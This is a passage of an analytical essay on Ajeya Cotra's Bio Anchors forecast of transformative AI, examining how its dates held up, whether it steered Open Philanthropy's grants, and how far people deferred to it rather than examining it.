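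The critic's argument is stronger. The past six years have tested the forecast of how fast effective compute grows, but they have hardly tested the anchors, because nobody will know how much computation TAI needs until somebody builds it. Alexander wrote that the anchors fit how far AI seems to have come and how far it seems to have left to go, but that is an impression, and he admitted that Cotra might just have been lucky.

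He also argued that METR's results rule out the short-horizon anchor, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds yet hasn't become transformative. He confuses METR's horizon, which describes finished systems, with Cotra's, which describes training. A model trained mostly on short steps might still learn to do long tasks.

The two also disagreed about whether Yudkowsky had been right to expect new methods. Alexander wrote that no such shift had happened. The critic pointed to reasoning models, which arrived in late 2024 and use extra computation to work through a problem before answering. Yudkowsky agreed with the critic, noting that his essay had said even a fairly small change within deep learning would upset Cotra's calculation. Alexander edited his own essay slightly in response.

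Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up at about that time on three of four measures. The exception was a coding test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Developers made several changes within a few months, including using much more reinforcement learning, so it is hard to say which mattered most. Wiblin concluded that the extra computation models use when answering had mattered less than people believed.

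Whether this was a new method or just faster algorithmic progress depends partly on how it is classified. Cotra's model can represent almost any invention that reduces the compute needed to build AI as a higher rate of algorithmic progress. This makes it easy to say afterwards that the structure was sound and an input was wrong, but it also makes the structure very hard to refute. The fact that it hasn't been refuted is therefore weaker evidence in its favour than Alexander suggests.

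Yudkowsky's own record is mixed. He was right that Cotra's date was probably too late and to distrust her estimate of algorithmic progress. But he gave no date of his own, and he was badly wrong to expect that models like GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3.

### Whether 2050 could still be right

Some readers of Alexander's essay thought it was too early to call the forecast wrong. One trusted it more than the newer dates, because Cotra had at least defined what she was predicting, while people use "AGI" for anything from today's chatbots to something impossible. An AI that writes nearly all of a company's code might produce far less economic growth than her definition requires. Alexander replied that Epoch AI was still predicting a later date for automating the whole economy, partly because the last steps of automating a job are often the hardest and partly because people may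 be reluctant to let AI take over. That reluctance would not delay TAI as Cotra defined it, since her date is for when the software exists, whether or not people use it.

The best evidence for a late date is how badly AI has done at work with unclear goals and slow feedback. Wiblin described a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco that AI systems were managing almost entirely by themselves. In two months, the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. On a new test of month-long office projects, the best model fully completed a project only about 3% of the time.

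Wiblin thinks such work is hard to train for because the results of a decision may not be visible for months. Cotra called this problem a long horizon, and it is a reason to keep some weight on her long-horizon anchor. At Epoch AI's growth rates, developers could afford that anchor's median compute requirement by the mid-2030s if algorithms kept improving threefold every year. The date is the early 2050s if Cotra's limits on algorithms and spending apply and training runs stop getting longer once they last a year.

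TAI in 2050 is therefore still possible in Cotra's model, but only if one of its more demanding anchors is right and algorithms soon stop improving. Wiblin's examples date from July 2026, and he thought AI was clearly getting better at this kind of work, though nobody had a good way to measure how fast.

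## Whether the report steered grants

In 2021 Yudkowsky argued that Cotra's method could not work. On December 20, 2025, he published *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, which set out what he had been telling people in private and asked anyone who knew better to correct him. He believed that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists more widely, especially in Oxford, had held badly derived views about when advanced AI would arrive and how likely it was to end in ruin. He also believed that these views had controlled funding, and that the foundation had promoted them at the expense of ones he considered saner.

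He cited Bio Anchors as an example of a bad timeline estimate and a report by Carlsmith as an example of a bad risk estimate. Carlsmith had broken the danger into a series of steps and multiplied their probabilities to get about 5%.

Part of the charge is first-hand, since Yudkowsky recalled foundation staff telling him in person that Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports represented the foundation's view and that this view would govern MIRI's chances of a grant. He said they advised MIRI to address its case to those premises, but he did not name them or give a date. The rest of the charge is his inference, as he more or less admitted when he called himself an outsider who had not engaged much with what he took to be a lost cause. He concluded from advice about how to approach the foundation that people who expected AI sooner had never had power over large sums.

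The foundation's grants to MIRI are weak evidence that the report steered funding. They ran from 2016 to 2020, and MIRI announced the largest, $7.7 million, in April 2020, five months before Cotra posted her draft. Bio Anchors might explain why MIRI didn't get more money afterwards, but only if MIRI asked for it and the foundation refused because of the report's forecast dates.

Yudkowsky also said he would change his mind if he saw evidence from before ChatGPT that people with median timelines of less than thirty years, or risk estimates above 10%, had decided how to spend substantial amounts, or that the foundation had put its reputation behind such views. He would not count letting dissenters speak or conceding a 10% chance of AI by 2036. He compared that concession to a man in an expensive suit on a sinking steamship announcing a 10% chance that it will sink within a week, while someone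 else tries to get the passengers into lifeboats.

### Dates in Oxford and around the foundation

The claim about Oxford is the easiest to check, because Toby Ord, a philosopher there, kept records. In 2017 he ran an exercise with well-known staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the university, though not with its director, Nick Bostrom. Each person independently drew a curve showing the probability that AGI would arrive by each year. The eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079.

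The median of these dates is 2034, and it stays there if any one person is dropped. Only two of the eight expected to wait more than thirty years. Ord, one of those who answered 2034, thought the dates had held up well and that Yudkowsky was wrong about Oxford. Ord was right about Oxford, at least as far as his colleagues were concerned. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, said that his own view of timelines at the time had been mistaken, but that nobody should treat him as representative of the others.

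Another commenter pointed to a 2017 report on existential risk, written with two Oxford groups for the Finnish foreign ministry. It quoted a survey in which the median AI expert gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040. This is weaker evidence than Ord's, because the report repeated other people's estimates and warned that they were unreliable.

Ord's colleagues did not control the foundation's money, however, and they drew their curves three years before Bio Anchors. MacAskill remembered a "Great AI Timelines Scare" in 2017, when a couple of leading safety researchers began arguing that AGI was five years away and many others, including close advisers to foundation staff, expected it in ten to twenty years. He had the impression, which he called subjective, that people around the foundation generally expected AGI earlier than Cotra's report forecast.

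A commenter in a fuller copy of the *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* thread recalled a private talk in 2018, hosted by about two people whom the foundation treated as senior advisers on AI. The hosts wanted to take early dates seriously but asked the audience to keep this confidential. They feared outsiders would hear that AI was important but not that it was dangerous. If the memory is accurate, it supports MacAskill's account of what advisers believed and Yudkowsky's account of what the public heard.

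Davidson's takeoff model raises the same problem. Its median was about ten years earlier than Cotra's, but he published it two months after ChatGPT came out, just outside Yudkowsky's window. An engineer who worked on it wrote that the basic model and argument existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021, and that Davidson spent the next year adding features, collecting comments and testing the results. Another commenter added that a large, slow organisation could hardly have noticed the change in public mood, reversed its policy and polished a long report in two months.

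That is a convincing answer to anyone who suspects that the foundation held the model back until early dates became respectable. It is a weaker answer to Yudkowsky, who had already said he would not be surprised to find other views inside the foundation. A spreadsheet on a colleague's computer shows that someone was working out an earlier date with the foundation's support, but it doesn't show whether that work affected any grants.

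### Which futures the money was meant for

A commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* gave the most direct reply about grants. The commenter had the impression that most of the foundation's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at futures with earlier AI and higher risk than Yudkowsky's thresholds, but wasn't sure how anyone would measure this. Many staff thought such futures were easier to influence, and many also had median estimates of less than thirty years. The commenter was sure that the foundation would have made very different grants if it had chosen them on the assumption that AI was more than thirty years away.

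The reasoning is sound, and simple arithmetic shows how far it goes. Suppose a dollar does m times as much good if TAI arrives by 2036 as it does if TAI arrives later, and let p be the probability that it arrives by 2036. The early futures account for more than half of the expected good when

m > (1 − p) / p

Cotra's model put p at about 18%, so m has to be at least 4.6. A funder who believed every number in Bio Anchors, including the median of 2052, could still sensibly spend most of its AI budget preparing for the years before 2036 if it thought its money would do about five times as much good there. The required m rises to 9 with Karnofsky's minimum of 10% and falls to 1.9 with the 35% that Cotra gave in August 2022.

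So the median matters much less than Yudkowsky assumed, but the forecast can still affect the budget through the probability it gives to early dates. Someone who puts p at 50% needs no multiplier, and could disagree substantially with a reader of Bio Anchors about how much to spend on urgent work.

The same arithmetic weakens the commenter's claim as a rebuttal. The threshold was thirty years, and Bio Anchors itself puts nearly half of its probability within thirty years of 2020. With odds that close to even, a slight preference for futures in which transformative AI arrives early is enough to send most of the money to them. The foundation could therefore have done exactly what the commenter described while fully accepting Cotra's forecast. The commenter also did not answer Yudkowsky's question about who held power over the money, and instead described which futures the money was for.

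A second commenter, who had overseen the foundation's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, came closer to answering him. This person cited Karnofsky's November 2021 probabilities as the best public record of what they had believed then and for several years before. They said they had spent a lot of time working out what the foundation should do if it had ten, five or three years left, and making sure it was already doing the most important of those things. They had thought a 10% to 50% chance of AGI by 2036 was enough to justify urgent action, and a bold bet compared with what most people believed.

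According to the former head of the programme, many of the people who expected AGI soonest wanted the foundation to fund alignment research more aggressively and put less effort into policy. Some thought it should maximise the amount of money it gave out. The former head was glad the foundation did neither, even assuming that AGI was now only a year away.

I take this to be the best evidence for Yudkowsky's factual claim anywhere in the thread, although its author was arguing against him.

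People with earlier timelines asked for different grants and did not get them. This does not show that the foundation was wrong to refuse, or that Cotra's report was the reason. The commenter objected to the spending plans, and a person can think a plan wasteful regardless of when they expect transformative AI.

The commenter who had put the foundation's median at about thirty years had worked at CHAI, a centre for AI safety research at Berkeley, while the foundation was funding it. They once asked one of the foundation's staff for an opinion, but the staff member declined to give it so that grantees would not tailor their beliefs to match. The commenter found this frustrating. Yudkowsky remembered the opposite, but staff may have been frank with one applicant and guarded with another.

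This commenter thought the foundation's timelines had made little difference to its grants for technical research, because nearly everyone wants to act on the possibility that AI will arrive early. They did not know whether the foundation was less willing to fund public warnings that AI was close. Timelines might matter more for such warnings, since it is hard to justify a campaign to alarm people about something decades away.

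### What the documents show

Karnofsky's May 2016 statement is the clearest written link between a timeline forecast and the foundation's funding. He wrote that believing in a better than 10% chance of TAI within twenty years was "important to prioritize the cause as highly as we're planning to". The foundation did use a forecast to set its priorities, but Karnofsky published it four years before Cotra's report.

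The estimate also hardly changed when the report came out. In 2021, when Bio Anchors' best guess was 18%, Karnofsky still gave at least a 10% chance of TAI by 2036. In its 2024 list of staff writings on AI, Open Philanthropy still linked the start of its funding to the 2016 statement.

The report therefore looks like a check on a plan the foundation had already adopted. Cotra found a plausible case for TAI within thirty years, so the foundation kept to the plan. Because the report confirmed the plan, its influence wouldn't show in the list of grants, even if a different finding would have changed hundreds of them.

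Individual staff had much freedom in any case. In an essay that September on how his thinking had changed, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that the foundation had designed its process to give major weight to the views of individual leaders and programme officers, including on grants. This fits its later insistence that it had no institutional view. It also means the relevant dates are those of the people who handled the AI grants.

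One of them, Luke Muehlhauser, may be the kind of dissenter Yudkowsky was asking about. Muehlhauser leads the foundation's grantmaking on AI governance and policy. In *lukeprog's quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum, he wrote that his own reading of the arguments since 2010 had been that building superintelligence under anything like current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone, which is far above a 10% risk. He was less sure when he also took account of what other people thought, and he was describing his past views years later. His statement gives no date for AI, so it addresses only the half of the charge that concerns risk.

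In the replies, a member of the foundation's staff wrote that it had never decided grants by majority vote and that its AI staff often disagreed about which grants were good enough. Another participant remembered staff saying, up to late 2023, that it would be extraordinary for the foundation to reject a grant that most of them thought much better than average. Both accounts can be true. An officer with unusual AI timelines could probably have pushed through a borderline grant, but would have had trouble changing the direction of the whole programme.

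Cotra had little direct control over AI grants in the period Yudkowsky asked about, since she did not lead technical AI safety grantmaking until 2024.

In its write-up of an early grant to MIRI, which a commenter cited, the foundation explained that any amount between $500,000 and $1.5 million would have been reasonable and that it chose the bottom of the range because of the signal a larger grant would send. The commenter had also heard a rumour that academics dismissed MIRI as cranks and that the foundation feared for its own credibility. The foundation's concern for its reputation predated Bio Anchors by several years and could by itself explain a cool attitude to MIRI.

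### Prizes for changing funders' minds

Two funders offered money to anyone who could show that their views on AI were wrong. The first was the Future Fund, which in September 2022 offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for essays that moved its probabilities far enough in either direction. It estimated a 20% chance of AGI by 2043 and, if AGI was built by 2070, a 15% chance of a catastrophe from losing control of it.

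The fund evidently did not copy its dates from Bio Anchors. Cotra's model gives TAI, a more demanding milestone, roughly a one in three chance by 2043. The fund collapsed with FTX that November, so nobody knows how its judges would have decided.

Open Philanthropy then ran its own contest on the same two subjects. Its staff judged how much each essay had informed their thinking, and an essay could win whichever way it changed their views. In September 2023 Open Philanthropy announced the winners, who shared $225,000, and gave another $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute.

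Yudkowsky said that the foundation had predictably given all of the money to arguments for later dates and lower risk. The awards look like this:

| Award | Argument | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Interest rates give no sign that investors expect TAI within thirty years | Later |
| $50,000 | Human evolution is no evidence that an AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its alignment | Lower risk |
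| $37,500 | AI systems are less than 1% likely to learn to deceive their trainers by default | Lower risk |
| $37,500 | Comparisons with past events can supply a starting estimate of the risk | Neither, mainly |
| $25,000 | Training AI to imitate people is probably safe | Lower risk |
| $25,000 | Allowing for uncertainty about each step makes low-risk futures more likely | Lower risk |
| $75,000 | Results of a forecasting tournament | Later, lower risk |

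He was almost right about the direction. Seven eighths of the $300,000 went to work that pointed towards later dates or lower risk, and none of the winners mainly argued for the opposite. Lin's $20,000 prize in 2022, for a review that would push Cotra's date later, fits this pattern. A reader of *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* concluded that the foundation must now be less worried, and asked by how much. The reader was advised in reply not to think of the foundation as having a single view.

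It is harder to tell from the awards what the foundation wanted. Yudkowsky thought it wanted to look daring while rewarding only the kind of disagreement it found comfortable. But the contest rewarded essays that told the judges something new, and by 2023 many people at the foundation expected AI much sooner than 2050. An essay that was new to such judges would tend to argue for a later date. The entrants may also have favored later dates to begin with. One commenter believed that the foundation held the contest only because the Future Fund had started one and then collapsed, and that the foundation's staff were not excited by the entries.

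The tournament led to a longer argument. Yudkowsky suspected that professional forecasters had worked out what the foundation wanted to hear. As an example, he said a group of superforecasters had given AI only a 1% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A commenter looked up the tournament's results and found that the figure was at least 5%.

The same commenter pointed out that if the forecasters had been trying to please the foundation, they would have been much more optimistic about AI. In 2022 they predicted that the most expensive training run would cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050, whereas Cotra had publicly predicted $1 billion for 2025.

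Yudkowsky conceded that they might simply have been bad at forecasting AI, but still thought they could have sensed which kind of disagreement the foundation would welcome. The timing gives that suspicion little support. The foundation had not paid for the tournament, which ended in October 2022, and recommended its $6.3 million for the institute only in December.

Both contests also took place too late to show what determined the foundation's grants in 2020 or 2021. They are evidence of the kinds of arguments the foundation valued, but only indirect evidence of how it decided what to fund.

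### Records that could settle it

The foundation's public list of grants is not enough to show whether the report steered its funding. One commenter searched the list for funding for a set of AI forecasts that Steinhardt commissioned, found none and assumed that the foundation had not paid for them. In fact, the foundation had paid the forecasting company, Hypermind, directly. General support grants are also hard to link to the report, because the recipient decides how to spend them. The four that Redwood received in 2021 paid for work that made sense whether AGI was ten years away or forty.

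Spending totals are also weak evidence of whether the report steered grants. If Cotra's forecast did steer them, the foundation should have changed its spending soon after August 2022, when she more than doubled her probability of TAI by 2036. But FTX collapsed and OpenAI released ChatGPT within the next four months, and either event would have changed the foundation's plans regardless of her forecast.

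The useful records are the reasons staff wrote down at the time. For grants that narrowly passed or failed between 2020 and 2022, internal notes might show whether an officer relied on a forecast date, where that date came from, and whether an earlier one would have reversed the decision. Budget papers might show whether the foundation used Cotra's probabilities to choose between AI and its other causes. A record of each AI officer's own timeline and recommended grants would directly answer Yudkowsky's question about dissenters.

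Any request for money that MIRI made after September 2020, along with the foundation's reply, would be enough to check whether the report affected MIRI's funding. If the foundation wrote in its notes on the request that MIRI's plans made sense only if AI came before 2050, Yudkowsky's recollection would be evidence of a funding decision. If it wrote instead about doubts over the research or its own reputation, Bio Anchors probably had little to do with the decision.

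## Whether people examined the report or deferred to it

Some people outside the foundation came to expect transformative AI (TAI) around 2050 after working through Cotra's spreadsheet, and others after hearing the date from someone they trusted. Both groups could give the same median, so asking for it might not distinguish them. Grant records might show why the foundation paid for a project, but they would not show why people outside it expected that date.

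Michael Aird distinguished independent impressions from all-things-considered beliefs in *Independent impressions* (2021), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. An independent impression is what you would believe if you ignored whether other people agree with you. You can use their arguments, but you can't count their belief as evidence. Your all-things-considered belief also takes into account who believes what and how reliable they are. For example, Aird thought that a permanent dystopia might be more likely than human extinction. Few people who had studied such risks agreed, so he gave the idea less weight when he chose what to work on. He still reported his original impression, because a community whose members share only their adjusted beliefs can become too certain and too uniform.

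People defer when they hold a view because someone else holds it, without having judged the reasons for it. Someone who checks Cotra's formula and finds it convincing is not deferring, even if every idea in it came from her.

Deferring is often sensible. A commenter on Aird's post noted that a patient with a minor ailment has little reason to check the doctor's reasoning before taking the medicine. Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote in *Deferring* (2022) that it lets people use other people's knowledge, though they may take longer to master the subject themselves. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, the former head of Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk wrote that they often looked for the least effort they could spend on a prediction and still make a good decision, like a trader who hedges against a range of prices without working out the exact odds of each. A small group whose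 plans make sense whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050 loses little by taking Cotra's date on trust, but it does harm if it then repeats the date as though it had worked it out itself.

People can find it hard to tell whether they are examining an argument or deferring to the person making it. When someone you admire gives you technical reasons for a date, you may think the reasons convinced you when you mostly trust the person. You also may not hear the counterarguments. The commenter who had worked at CHAI defended Bio Anchors in detail but admitted to deferring on its comparison of human designs with nature's. The commenter could not have repeated that comparison without relying on the original choice of what to measure, and it is a large part of the case for using the brain as a guide at all.

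### Clarke's ten people

Sam Clarke, a researcher at GovAI, which studies AI governance, wrote in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (October 2022) that it had become fashionable to ask people for their timelines. He suspected that only a small fraction had done the work to form their own and that most were deferring to others without saying so. If so, people were treating each other's dates as separate evidence when they all came from the same small group, which he put at ten people as an example. He had no data yet.

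He worried that hearing the same dates repeatedly would make people overconfident and lead them to think the question was nearly settled. Friends might also converge on a date for no good reason. People who don't say whom they defer to also don't have to explain their choice. *Dangers of deference* (2022) adds that the problem gets worse when people choose whom to follow based on how many others already follow that person.

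A commenter recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people told him AI was about to reach a certain threshold. They said they believed this because many smart people they trusted did. He spoke to a couple of those trusted people, who had also heard it from smart people and traced it to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later. Deferring had given everyone a correct belief, but the dozen opinions provided about as much evidence as one.

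Clarke proposed that people say where their dates came from. In one of his sample answers, someone has spent half an hour putting their own numbers into Bio Anchors and got 2030, but doesn't know the report well enough to say whether they accept its assumptions. In another, the speaker defers to Cotra because she seems to have thought about the question most. Either answer is much more useful to a listener than "2030" or "2040" alone.

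### How much agreement is worth

Statisticians can estimate how much information is lost when sources are dependent. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources provides as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (2009) describes the simplest case, in which every pair of experts is equally correlated.

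Suppose n people each estimate a date, their errors all have the same variance, s², and the errors of any two people have correlation r. The average of their dates then has an error variance of

s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent estimates has a variance of s²/m. If you set the two equal, you get the number of independent views that the n connected ones are worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

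Nobody has measured r for AI timelines, so the numbers in this table are invented to show how the formula works.

| Correlation between errors | Worth of 10 views | Worth of 100 views |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

When views have a correlation of 0.8, ten of them carry about as much information as 1.2 independent ones, and adding more people cannot raise that above 1.25. Clemen and Winkler write in their abstract that the value of each additional source can fall very rapidly.

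Hidden deference misleads people because they don't know that the correlation r is high. Suppose each person's date has a standard error of 15 years, another invented figure. A listener who thinks ten people worked independently will give their average a standard error of 4.7 years. If r is 0.8, the true standard error is 13.6 years, almost three times as large. With Clarke's remedy, the listener would know how little the ten views add to one another, though the views would be no more informative.

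The formula is about shared errors, and people can share an error without deferring to the report. Anyone who examined Cotra's spreadsheet carefully but kept her rate of algorithmic progress made the same mistake as someone who copied her date. Davidson built a new model and still kept roughly that rate. Careful readers are independent sources only on the parts they work out differently, as Hobbhahn did with algorithmic progress.

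### The October 2022 survey

Clarke's post also invited readers to take a survey, which Kokotajlo had suggested. Clarke asked them to name, in order, the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines, and they could name themselves. Ninety-one users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong answered. Clarke and McCaffary published the results in March 2023 in *Deference on AI timelines*.

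The two most common answers were Cotra and the respondent's own "inside view", meaning their independent impression. Respondents gave each of these at least twice as often as any other answer. Four people came next, each named roughly twice as often as anyone ranked below them.

| Answer | How often, compared with Cotra |
|---|---|
| Own inside view | Also at least twice as often as any answer below |
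| Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Karnofsky | At most half as often |
| All other answers, including Metaculus, MIRI and the Bio Anchors report | At most about a quarter as often |

Clarke and McCaffary also scored the answers by giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. This changed the order slightly but left the same three levels.

They then grouped people whose views rested on similar assumptions or arguments. According to McCaffary's *AI timelines deference*, which holds the code for the analysis, they looked for people who had written a report together or often expressed similar views in public. The Open Philanthropy group consisted of Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the Bio Anchors report, and the MIRI group consisted of Yudkowsky and MIRI. Judging by the ratios in the table, respondents chose the Open Philanthropy group at least about twice as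 often as the MIRI group.

This grouping supports part of Clarke's suspicion. Karnofsky had called Bio Anchors the most informative forecast he knew, and Christiano had helped start the discussions that led to it. The views of Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano were therefore probably worth much less than three independent views, though someone who named all three may have thought they were drawing on three sources.

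Many people named themselves, which seems to count against Clarke, but a commenter suspected that some had claimed an inside view because it is "cool" to have one. Another suggested reading the results as a list of whom people *claim* to defer to. Anonymous answers don't solve this, because people may not want to admit even to themselves that they lack a view of their own. One respondent could not remember whether they had claimed an inside view but thought they might have been too eager to do so. They had really had a mixture of confusion, strong intuitions and beliefs picked up from people around them, including Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates.

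If this was common, the survey understates how much people relied on Cotra. The same is true if some of the people named less often were deferring to her, as the first commenter suspected.

The respondents chose to take part after seeing a post about deference, so they may have thought about the subject more than other forum users. Clarke and McCaffary doubted that they were representative. The survey also did not measure how much weight people gave each name, so someone who relied on Cotra for nearly everything and someone who relied on her only slightly could both list her first. Respondents also had to decide for themselves how much checking a view needed before it counted as an independent impression.

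Clarke ran the survey two months after Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 and did not ask for dates, so respondents who named her may have meant either one. They also named Cotra at least four times as often as they named her report. Clarke had asked *whom* they deferred to, so they would naturally have answered with a person, and the difference may not mean that they trusted her more than the model.

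### The weights Epoch AI's staff gave

People who knew the model well ranked the sources differently. In January 2023, Epoch AI published a review of ten forecasts of transformative or general AI, with weights from eight of its staff. The staff had good reason to know Bio Anchors, since Epoch AI had published a detailed guide to it the year before.

The staff weighted five models by how likely each was to have essentially accurate assumptions and methods. They separately weighted five judgment-based forecasts by how likely the forecasters were to be well calibrated. The weights in each set add up to one.

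| Model | Average weight | Forecast by judgment | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | 0.50 | Samotsvety | 0.40 |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | 0.28 | Metaculus | 0.23 |
| Past jumps in economic growth | 0.16 | Cotra, 2022 | 0.17 |
| Rate of major AI discoveries | 0.03 | Karnofsky, 2021 | 0.12 |
| Simulating a human brain | 0.03 | 2022 survey of AI researchers | 0.08 |

Samotsvety is a small team of forecasters with strong competition records. Epoch AI's staff gave it more than twice as much weight as Cotra's personal forecast, and they also weighted Metaculus more heavily than her forecast. In Clarke's survey, forum users had named Cotra at least four times as often as Metaculus.

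The two exercises are not fully comparable. Epoch AI's staff could not choose themselves, and the review left out Kokotajlo because he had not explained his forecast in enough detail. The Samotsvety and Metaculus forecasters may also have read Bio Anchors, so someone who preferred them to Cotra could still have been relying indirectly on some of her reasoning.

The staff trusted the model much more than Cotra's own date, but they disagreed about how much weight the model deserved. One person gave Bio Anchors a weight of 0.83 and Cotra's personal forecast 0.47, the highest weight her forecast received, while another gave them 0.14 and 0.05. Across all eight staff members, the two weights have a correlation of about 0.6. Finding the argument good could lead people to trust Cotra, or the reverse, so we can't tell from these figures which came first.

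Giving Bio Anchors half the weight did not bring the combined forecast close to its date. When Epoch AI combined the five models, the median was 2089, because some of the others put most of their probability after 2100. The combined median of the judgment forecasts was 2045. Epoch AI warned that neither figure necessarily matched what its staff believed.

### Why people adopted the forecast

There are at least six explanations for why Bio Anchors became so widely used, and several could be true at once. Each would leave different evidence.

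| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| The argument persuaded people | They can defend the inputs, and they change their dates when someone corrects one |
| They had no better model | They stop using Bio Anchors when a better one appears |
| They trusted Cotra | They follow her to 2040 in 2022 |
| They depended on the funder | Grantees state dates closer to the foundation's than similar people without grants do |
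| The funder chose people who already agreed | Grantees held similar dates before their first grant |
| The foundation got an answer it was comfortable with | The forecast fits what its staff already believed, and changes when opinion around them changes |

The argument persuaded some people. Shah adopted the spreadsheet's result after changing its inputs, and Kokotajlo said working with the model had changed his intuitions. But people who put in their own numbers got medians ranging from about 2030 for Kokotajlo to 2065 for Alexander. If careful readers end up 35 years apart, a large group that agrees on 2050 probably includes people who didn't put in their own numbers. This evidence is limited, because someone who checked the model and agreed with Cotra had less reason to publish.

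The lack of a better model also mattered. The foundation's former head of AI risk knew of very few people who had disagreed with the foundation in comparably specific terms and been more correct, though he credited Kokotajlo as an exception. The commenter from CHAI called models like Bio Anchors "the worst form of timelines prediction" except for all the others tried.

That led to a dispute in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* about how far the best available argument should move someone if it is still weak. Another commenter argued that it should hardly move them, because you could find a weak argument for almost any date, so finding one for 2050 is little evidence for that date. The commenter from CHAI replied that someone who starts with only vague opinions can learn a lot from an argument with even a loose connection to reality. But they agreed that it would usually be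 a mistake to adopt the resulting distribution directly or to stop looking at other arguments. By that standard, the report could justify a large change of mind, but not repeating "2050" without considering other arguments.

The number of new forum links to the report fell after 2023, when Davidson published his model. We would expect this if people had used Bio Anchors because nothing better existed, but they may just have lost interest in an old report.

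The survey gives the most support to trust in the author as the explanation, though the results can't separate trust in Cotra from trust in the foundation that employed her. The commenter from CHAI remembered a lot of deference to the foundation in some communities. They guessed that it came more from the staff's reputation as good thinkers than from its money, and compared it to the deference Yudkowsky receives on LessWrong. They thought both groups underestimate how much they defer.

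A commenter on Clarke's post proposed a survey that could measure trust more directly. The researcher would ask people for a probability, show them someone else's, and then ask again. If some people were shown an AI expert's probability and others a layperson's, the researcher could see how much the source affected their answers. Repeating this with Cotra's name, the foundation's name and no name would help separate trust in the author from trust in the funder.

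Nearly all the evidence about dependence on the funder is testimony from people on one side or the other. Asked how funding affected research, Yudkowsky said in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* that he expected a combination of selection and researchers "knowing implicitly where their bread is buttered", but could not say how much each contributed. The commenter from CHAI answered that they and their colleagues were too opinionated to copy the foundation's views, and that its staff tried to keep those views from them anyway. But a grantee who wanted to guess those views could read Cotra's draft online. Few people would admit to changing their beliefs for money, or even notice it, so the commenter's denial doesn't settle the matter.

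Clarke did not ask respondents whether the foundation funded them, so his survey can't show whether grantees answered differently from others. None of the grantee documents described earlier based a plan on the report, so it is hard to see what a grantee would have gained by pretending to agree with its date.

If the foundation had selected people who already agreed, grantees would match its views without anyone changing their mind. Redwood fits this explanation fairly well, since it shared Cotra's assumption that advanced AI would come from methods like those of 2020. MIRI is a counterexample, since the foundation gave it millions of dollars while Yudkowsky was already acting as if he expected AI well before 2050. Testing this explanation properly would require knowing what grantees believed before they applied.

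Yudkowsky's main explanation is about how the foundation got its forecast. He argued that any bureaucracy can commission a 169-page report full of equations and graphs, and will somehow assign it to someone who sincerely reaches a conclusion that doesn't shock it. He blamed Cotra, the report's author, less than the people who chose and rewarded her. If he was right, the report's length and care were not good reasons for readers to trust it.

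Some of the evidence fits this view. Cotra's forecast did not change the foundation's plan. Her 2022 revision moved towards her friends' views and relied mostly on evidence she already had in 2020, so she could evidently have reached an earlier date then.

Other evidence fits Yudkowsky's explanation less well. Alexander came to doubt it because the input that contributed most to the forecast's error, algorithmic progress, rested on almost the only suitable study available. The foundation also published Davidson's work on priors, with a median after 2100, and later his takeoff model, with a median of 2043, so it was not insisting on one comfortable date. Yudkowsky's explanation is also hard to test, because almost any forecast an institution accepts can later look like one it was comfortable with.

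### Publishing the reasoning

Defenders of the foundation replied that it had published its reasoning so that people could challenge it. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a commenter said that such reports were published partly to get pushback. The commenter was discussing Carlsmith's report on risk, but the point applies at least as well to Cotra's, because she had asked for criticism and published her spreadsheet. The same commenter recalled that many people in effective altruism had expected AI even later than the date in Cotra's report, so the report had probably moved some of them in the right direction.

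Yudkowsky answered that he would not have objected if the foundation had labelled the report as obviously wrong but possibly useful to build on. He also believed that his 2021 critique had roughly no effect on the foundation. However, Karnofsky replied to that critique within weeks, and Cotra credited Kokotajlo when she revised her date.

Publishing the reasoning helped people who were willing to examine it, but may also have encouraged others to defer to the report. A reader who sees a long derivation, an open spreadsheet and a list of thoughtful critics can easily assume someone else has checked the numbers. Many people did check them, but few looked closely at algorithmic progress.
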